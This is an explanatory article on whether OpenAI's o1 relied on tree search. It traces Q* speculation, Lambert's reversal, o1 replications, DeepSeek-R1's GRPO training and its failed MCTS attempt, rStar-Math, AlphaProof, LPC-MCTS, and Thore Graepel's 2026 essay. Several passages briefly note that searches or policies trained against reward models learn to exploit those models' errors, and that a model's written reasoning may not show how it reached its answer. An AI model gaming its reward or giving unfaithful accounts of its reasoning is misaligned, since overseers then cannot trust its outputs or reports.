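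His evidence came from OpenAI's published research and its hiring. In 2021 the company released GSM8K and a paper in which a model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a second model, the verifier, picked the best. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger without a verifier. In May 2023 OpenAI followed with a verifier that scored every step, trained on human judgments of 800,000 steps. A model that proposes steps and another that scores them look a lot like AlphaGo's policy and value networks, and Tree of Thoughts had just shown how to search with such a pair.

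OpenAI had also hired Noam Brown, who had built superhuman poker programs. In June 2023 he wrote that he would try to make the search methods used for such games "truly general". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and until recently Brown's colleague there, thought Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt at planning. The name was consistent with this guess, since Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action in reinforcement learning, including in AlphaGo.

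All of this showed that OpenAI was interested in verifiers and in using more computation per answer, but not that it was using tree search. Choosing the best of 100 finished solutions requires no search over steps, and a verifier that scores steps can either re-rank finished solutions or guide a search. Lee also saw an obstacle because AlphaGo could determine the winner of a game automatically, while OpenAI was still paying people to check steps as late as May 2023.

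### What OpenAI said about o1

OpenAI released the first o1 models on September 12, 2024. The models write a long chain of thought before answering, which OpenAI hid from users, partly for competitive reasons. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to use its chain of thought well. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* that a representative had called o1 a "model" and "not a system" in a question-and-answer session for developers.

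Three members of the team said more in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown recalled long discussions about how to make a model backtrack, notice its mistakes or try another approach. The team eventually tried simply letting the model think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and the abilities they had been trying to design appeared almost by themselves.

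Lightman had spent most of two and a half years on mathematics at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues had built "various different bespoke systems". The new model outscored them all. He saw it get stuck in its chains of thought, write that something was wrong and look for another approach, which he had not expected from a model that only predicts the next token.

Brown also said that AlphaGo owed much of its strength to the 30 seconds or so it spent on each move, but that its method of thinking, MCTS, suited Go and did not work in poker. He liked that o1's way of thinking longer applied to many domains.

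These remarks make it unlikely that o1 runs a tree search when it answers a question, but they are weaker evidence about its training. The team could reveal only so much in the interview, and OpenAI has not published o1's training method. A model could learn from solutions that a tree search found and still write a single chain of thought when it answers. Most of the argument that followed was about this possibility.

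### Four candidate explanations

In a late 2024 lecture, *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, Rush and Ritter collected the public evidence about o1 and set out four possible explanations of how it worked, which they called "suspects". They assumed that the released o1 was a single language model writing one coherent chain of thought, and that it had learned its behavior instead of copying expert examples.

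| Suspect | How training would work | Points in favor | Points against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains of thought and train on the successful ones | Very simple; worked in earlier research | No evidence that it teaches correction or planning; wasteful |
| Process rewards | Use scores for steps to steer the sampling, then train on the successes | Guidance during a solution helps | Perhaps not enough for planning; one chain must both write and judge |
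| AlphaZero-style search | Search a tree with a guide, then train both the policy and the guide | Great success in games; can absorb more training compute | Costly and complex; OpenAI's comments and rumors pointed elsewhere |
| Learning to correct | Start from a failed chain, find a correction, train on the whole text | Teaches correction; needs one model in use | Complex training; little evidence |

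The last two can overlap. In Stream of Search, which Rush and Ritter discuss under learning to correct, a program runs a tree search with backtracking and records everything it tried, including dead ends, as one continuous text. A language model trained on such texts learns to search within its own chain of thought, so it needs no separate tree search at inference. Backtracking in o1's output is therefore compatible with tree search in training, but is not evidence of it, because the o1 team reported that backtracking emerged from reinforcement learning.

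### Lambert's change of mind

Lambert took opposite positions on o1 within three months. In September 2024 he wrote that it was "definitely trained with an RL-based 'search' algorithm". He thought that training rewarded individual steps, and that when answering, the model generated several candidates for each step, scored them and continued with the best. He knew of OpenAI's remark that o1 was not a system, but suspected that the remark was incomplete.

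He had three main reasons. o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens, but he doubted that it was larger than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, so he concluded that the price must cover extra computation. OpenAI had also published a chart in which accuracy rose steadily with the computation used for an answer, which suggested a setting that could be adjusted, such as the number of branches. And the sample chains of thought wandered and doubled back, which he did not expect from ordinary left-to-right generation.

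By December he had changed his mind. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he argued that large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable results could explain o1 without a tree or a reward for every step. After watching Rush's lecture, he now thought OpenAI could have made the chart by sampling many answers to each question, sorting them by length and plotting the accuracy of each group.

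He also had some evidence from his own work on Tülu 3, an open model. When he and his colleagues ran reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers for longer than usual, the model began to write phrases such as "wait, let me check that" several times in a chain of thought. When asked, in effect, whether OpenAI used MCTS in training, he now answered with a plain no.

The Tülu observation is the best part of this argument because it shows the behavior arising without tree search. The rest relies on much the same public material as his first theory. He also made new guesses, including that OpenAI used other language models to find where a failed chain went wrong and write a better continuation.

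### Replications that kept the tree

Several groups trying to reproduce o1 still made search central to their methods. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first month of one such attempt, which began when o1 came out. Its method, "journey learning", resembles Stream of Search. It builds a tree of reasoning steps and picks a path that includes wrong turns before reaching the correct answer. A language model then adds explanations of what went wrong and why the solution changes course, and the policy trains on the complete text.

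With only 327 training examples, journey learning beat training on direct solutions by 8.4 and 8.0 points on MATH-500 in tests with two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. That is about 40 more problems solved out of 500, which suggests that texts with mistakes and corrections make useful training data. Qin and colleagues also called journey learning the most crucial part of o1's technology that they had "successfully decoded". Their experiment can't support that claim, because it compares two ways of training a small model, and neither is known to be OpenAI's.

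The same group soon turned to an easier source of long chains of thought. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (November 2024) used distillation, which means training on text written by a stronger model, and described it as cheaper and more reliable than the alternatives. This made tree search unnecessary for anyone who only wanted a good reasoning model. But distillation needs an existing reasoning model to learn from, so it doesn't show how to build the first one. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, also objected that the teacher's ability limits what the student can learn.

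In their December 2024 roadmap to o1, Zeng and colleagues wrote that search was crucial in both training and use. They define search broadly, so this conflicts less with Lambert's new position than it seems to. They count sampling several answers and keeping the best as a tree search of depth one, and they also count a model revising its own work within one chain of thought. They expected o1 to search by revision when it answers questions. OpenAI's examples read like successive revisions, and a tree over such long chains would require a lot of computation. Heavy search guided by a reward model also tends to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors, so accuracy should eventually fall with more computation, whereas o1's kept rising.

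Zeng and colleagues and Lambert disagreed mainly about training. Zeng and colleagues expected OpenAI to train with either best-of-several sampling or tree search, using outside checks such as running code. They argued that long chains of thought allow so many possibilities that a model sampling on its own would rarely find good ones and would learn too slowly. Lambert thought that sampling, checkable answers and a lot of reinforcement learning were enough. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 provided the first large public test of Lambert's claim.

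## DeepSeek-R1, the turn to plain reinforcement learning, and tree search since 2025

DeepSeek released two reasoning models on January 20, 2025: R1, the finished product, and R1-Zero, an experiment that comes closer to testing Lambert's claim. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied plain reinforcement learning directly to a base model trained only on web pages and e-books. The model was trained on whole sampled answers and rewarded for correct results, with no search tree and no scores for single steps. R1 had similar training plus several stages of fine-tuning. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in Nature in September 2025, explains the training.

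### Rewarding answers relative to their group

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers. A program compares each final answer with the key, or runs the code if the question asks for code, and gives the answer a reward r. GRPO then turns the rewards into relative scores, called advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

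If the model writes eight answers and two are correct, a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one gives a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct answer then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, it would score +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight were correct, or all wrong, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

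Training makes answers with positive scores more probable and the others less probable, by maximizing the group's average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β · KL

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The clip limits the gain from any one answer. With ε = 0.2, for example, raising a correct answer's probability by more than 20 percent brings no further benefit. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that distance.

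The group's mean replaces PPO's value model as the source of the expected result with which each answer is compared. A value model is usually about as large as the policy, so leaving it out saves a lot of memory and computation. DeepSeek-AI also argues that values are especially hard to learn for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. This difficulty is an equally good reason not to use a value model to guide tree search through such chains.

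In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, PPO at its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after tuning it did nearly as well. The tuned setting relies less on the value model, because the policy learns from the actual final reward and uses the value estimate only as a baseline.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. The base model may already have seen o1-style reasoning, since DeepSeek trained it in late 2024 and acknowledges that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek had also run the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, an open mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 updates, that model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME and 18.1 percent on the 2025 contest, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 percent for the instruction-tuned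 version of Qwen2-Math-7B.

This control run makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to copied reasoning. But the starting model matters a great deal. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models' answers grew longer and more repetitive. Zeng and colleagues had expected sampling to find too few good chains of thought to learn from, and they seem to have been right about these weaker models.

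### DeepSeek's failed tree search

DeepSeek had also tried the AlphaZero approach. It prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that a program could split an answer into parts. It then used MCTS, guided by a value model trained in advance, to search for answers to a collection of questions. DeepSeek trained both the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the cycle. TS-LLM's designers had run a single round and hoped to run more.

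DeepSeek ran into two problems when it scaled up the method. First, text has far more possible continuations than chess, so DeepSeek capped how far the search could extend each node. The model could then get stuck in local optima, solutions better than the nearby alternatives but worse than others outside the tree. Feng and colleagues had seen a similar problem on GSM8K, where TS-LLM lost its advantage over sampling when the tree was narrow. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, so its errors affect all the training data. DeepSeek found a fine-grained value model hard to train, and without better value estimates, the next round of training could bring little improvement.

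DeepSeek rejected process reward models for related reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, automatic labels for them may be unreliable, and human labels are too expensive at scale. A policy trained against such a model also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

DeepSeek-AI cautions that these failures do not mean the methods can't produce good reasoning models. It found that MCTS can improve answers when paired with a pre-trained value model, but that repeated self-improvement remained unsolved. The account describes what went wrong for an experienced team, but it gives no accuracy figures, tree sizes or compute for the attempt, so readers can't tell from it how much a better-designed search would have gained.

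### Searching within a chain of thought

A tree search keeps its branches in a program outside the model, while a long chain of thought can keep them in the text. The model tries a step, checks it, writes that the step is wrong, and goes back to an earlier point. *Kimi k1.5*, a January 2025 report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, develops this idea and treats the length of the text as the search budget. The same idea underlies Stream of Search.

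Moonshot trained its model with up to 128,000 tokens of context and used no MCTS, value model or process reward model. The model scored 77.5 percent on the 2024 AIME and 96.2 percent on MATH-500, about the same as o1. Moonshot's report argues that an accurate value model would discourage wrong steps by giving them a low value, even though a model learns something useful when it makes a mistake and recovers. Rewarding only the final answer lets the model learn from those recoveries.

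A chain of thought also preserves more from failed attempts than a search tree does. The failed work stays in the context, so the next attempt can reuse a calculation or avoid the same error, whereas MCTS passes only a number from an abandoned branch to the rest of the tree. However, the model has to make its attempts one after another, and nothing forces it to return to the best alternative.

DeepSeek's figures fit this explanation. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 solved 61.8 percent and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought, solved 24.7 percent with an average of 711 tokens. Voting over 16 of its answers barely helped, though together they used more tokens than R1 did. DeepSeek-AI says the gap exists because independent samples can't build on each other. But R1 and GPT-4o are different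 models with different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking.

Other methods can still help a model that backtracks in text. R1 sometimes follows a wrong line of reasoning to the end of a chain. A majority vote over several chains raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 79.8 to 86.7 percent, and DeepSeek suggests that MCTS could also complement long reasoning.

### Searches that produced gains

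In the same month as R1, Guan, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft reported more success with the training loop in *rStar-Math*. Each step in their trees consists of an explanation and Python code, and the search discards steps whose code fails to run. Code that runs can still be wrong, but the filter removes many bad steps with little computation. The search then scores the surviving steps by how often they lead to correct answers. A second model learns only to prefer the best steps to the worst, which requires less precision than learning the scores directly, as a value model does.

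Without search, the policy's accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8 percent to 69.6, 73.6, 75.8 and 78.4 percent over four rounds using 747,000 problems. With search over 64 solutions, it reached 90.0 percent, ahead of o1-preview's 85.5. Training on solutions found by search produced a policy about five points better than training on solutions from rejection sampling, a much clearer advantage than TS-LLM or ReST-MCTS* had shown.

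rStar-Math's gain looks larger because it is measured from a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of that model already scored 83.6 percent with a single answer. The first round of rStar-Math also relied on solutions from a model with 236 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned the same base model on text written by R1, and the resulting model scored 92.8 percent on MATH-500 and 55.5 percent on the 2024 AIME, writing one chain per problem. rStar-Math scored 53.3 percent on the AIME with search. Its loop worked, but imitating a model trained by plain reinforcement learning worked at least as well, though both methods needed a much larger teacher.

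Unlike the other systems, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof can check every step exactly, because it writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can verify. Lean either rejects a proposed step or returns what remains to be proved, so the search never builds on an invalid step. The search still needs a value model to estimate how far a proof is from completion. AlphaProof also adds new candidate steps at positions the search visits often, so it isn't limited to a small, fixed set of candidates as TS-LLM was.

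At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it earned a silver-medal score. The contestants had nine hours in total, while AlphaProof needed two to three days for each solution. It spent that time training on variants of the problem as well as searching, so the result does not measure search alone.

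The November 2025 Nature paper *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* measures the effects of search and training separately. On past Olympiad problems, more search raised the share solved from about 33 to 44 percent, but this took 360 times the computation (twelve hours instead of two minutes on one specialised chip). Training on problem variants, at up to 500 chip-days per problem, raised it to about 58 percent. Exact checking is also no longer the only way to reach this level. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at that year's Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit.

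*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, September 2025) uses MCTS during reinforcement learning to generate the answers that the policy learns from. Wu and colleagues' premise is that sampling stops finding new solutions late in training. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had long reinforcement learning and averaged 61.7 percent on six mathematics benchmarks. DeepSearch raised the average to 62.95 percent in about 330 GPU-hours, while continued training without the tree reached 62.0 percent in about 1,880 GPU-hours. The accuracy gain over training without the tree is under one point, so the better argument for DeepSearch is that it used less than a fifth of the computation.

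### What the visit counts measure

In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that tree-search training often gains little over GRPO. They cite DeepSearch and DeepSeek's failed attempt, along with a report that another tree method, TreePO, performs about as well as GRPO. They attribute this to MCTS keeping a separate visit count for every branch, even when several branches express the same idea in different words.

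Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe a search tree in which branches A and B solve a problem by the same substitution and C takes a different approach. The search has visited A eight times and B and C once each. Standard MCTS gives B and C the same exploration bonus, although B offers almost nothing new. They prove that, in a simplified model where every inferior strategy has m equivalent wordings, counting visits to each wording separately eventually multiplies the search effort spent on those strategies by m. The near-identical continuations that *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* found suggest that such duplication is common.

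Their method, LPC-MCTS, replaces the counts with estimates from a small layer added to the language model. Each time the search visits a piece of text, it pairs the model's internal representation of the text with a new set of random coin flips, each +1 or −1. The added layer is trained to predict the flips. Since they are random, its best prediction for a representation seen n times is the average of the n sets of flips. The expected square of each number in that average is 1/n, so inverting the square gives an estimate of the count. Similar representations produce similar predictions, so visits to one wording also raise the estimated counts of others.

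Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested two models on five mathematics contests and let the models run code. Their training baseline was DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Answering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Single answers | 21.6 | 52.0 |
| DAPO | MCTS | 27.5 | 59.7 |
| MCTS | Single answers | 22.3 | 53.3 |
| MCTS | MCTS | 27.8 | 62.1 |
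| LPC-MCTS | Single answers | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| LPC-MCTS | MCTS | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| LPC-MCTS | LPC-MCTS | 32.8 | 66.5 |

Using the new counts throughout beats standard MCTS by 5.0 and 4.4 points. Most of that gain comes from the search at answering time. When the trained models give single answers, LPC-MCTS beats DAPO by 2.6 and 2.0 points, but it beats the best DAPO variant with an exploration bonus by only 0.3 and 0.2 points, so the tree adds very little to policy training beyond what a simpler bonus provides.

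The gain at answering time is larger but harder to interpret. The search rewards finished answers that agree with the majority, so it gets some of the benefit of voting, while the single-answer rows get none. A majority vote with the same number of tokens would be a better baseline. The added layer is frozen after training, so its counts reflect how familiar a kind of step was in training and don't change as the search explores a new problem. The improvement may come more from favoring unusual steps than from remembering which ideas the search has already tried.

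On seven question-answering benchmarks, where the models look up facts in Wikipedia, the overall gains over standard MCTS were only 2.3 and 1.7 points. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues point out that these trees had fewer real alternatives, averaging 1.8 effective branches at the first level, compared with 4.1 in mathematics.

### Where search pays

Wei and colleagues conclude in their survey that tree search works best when a program can reliably check the final result, as with numerical answers or software tests. In those areas, papers on MCTS methods commonly report gains of 10 to 40 percent over greedy decoding. Greedy decoding produces only one answer, so these gains include any improvement that would have come from using the extra computation to sample more answers. They also rate search as fragile for tasks that combine retrieval with reasoning, because the available scores are noisy and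 the checks are only partial.

How a search uses its token budget also matters. In tests by Miyamoto and colleagues, the MCTS variant that beat repeated sampling explored less as its tokens ran out, so it needed a token limit set in advance.

### Thore Graepel's case for search

In the autumn of 2026, Thore Graepel, a core member of the AlphaGo team, argued in an MIT Technology Review essay that today's language models still lack real search. Its title was, in effect, "Don't be fooled, LLMs don't reason". ASCII.jp's *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？* ("Can intuition-driven LLMs play Move 37?") carries an abstract of the Japanese edition under Graepel's name. *AlphaGo核心作者* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarizes the essay in detail and covers the debate it set off.

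Graepel's main example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The policy network estimated the chance of a human expert playing the move at about one in 10,000, but the search selected it after examining where it led. Graepel argues that a chain of thought adds no comparable mechanism, because the model still predicts the next token and only takes longer to answer. He also objects that a language model keeps no record of its hypotheses for others to inspect, that its knowledge and reasoning are inseparable, and that its stated reasoning may not be how it reached the answer.

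Yann LeCun agreed that real reasoning requires search. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that all three objections apply to people too. Graepel answered that people reason well only with help, such as pen and paper and the scientific method. Duvenaud responded that giving language models similar tools should then be enough, and asked whether Graepel was planning to do that.

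Graepel has a commercial interest in the question. Constantin (2026), in *Metis Reasoning*, reports that Graepel left Google DeepMind that summer and co-founded a London company of that name to apply AlphaGo's lessons to general reasoning. The company's system would keep an explicit record of its knowledge and the uncertainty in it, choose steps by how much they reduce that uncertainty, and accept a claim only when a separate judge finds enough evidence.

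The results from R1 and Kimi k1.5 count against the part of Graepel's argument that treats a chain of thought as merely prolonged intuition. Models that predict one token at a time turned out to be able to check their work and change course. The results don't undermine his point about inspection, since a correct answer doesn't show that the written reasoning produced it, and in medicine or engineering, knowing how an answer was reached can matter as much as its accuracy. But his design depends on a judge that would have to weigh evidence in fields without an answer key, whereas AlphaGo's value network learned from games with a definite winner. DeepSeek found a step-by-step judge hard to train even for problems that had an answer key.
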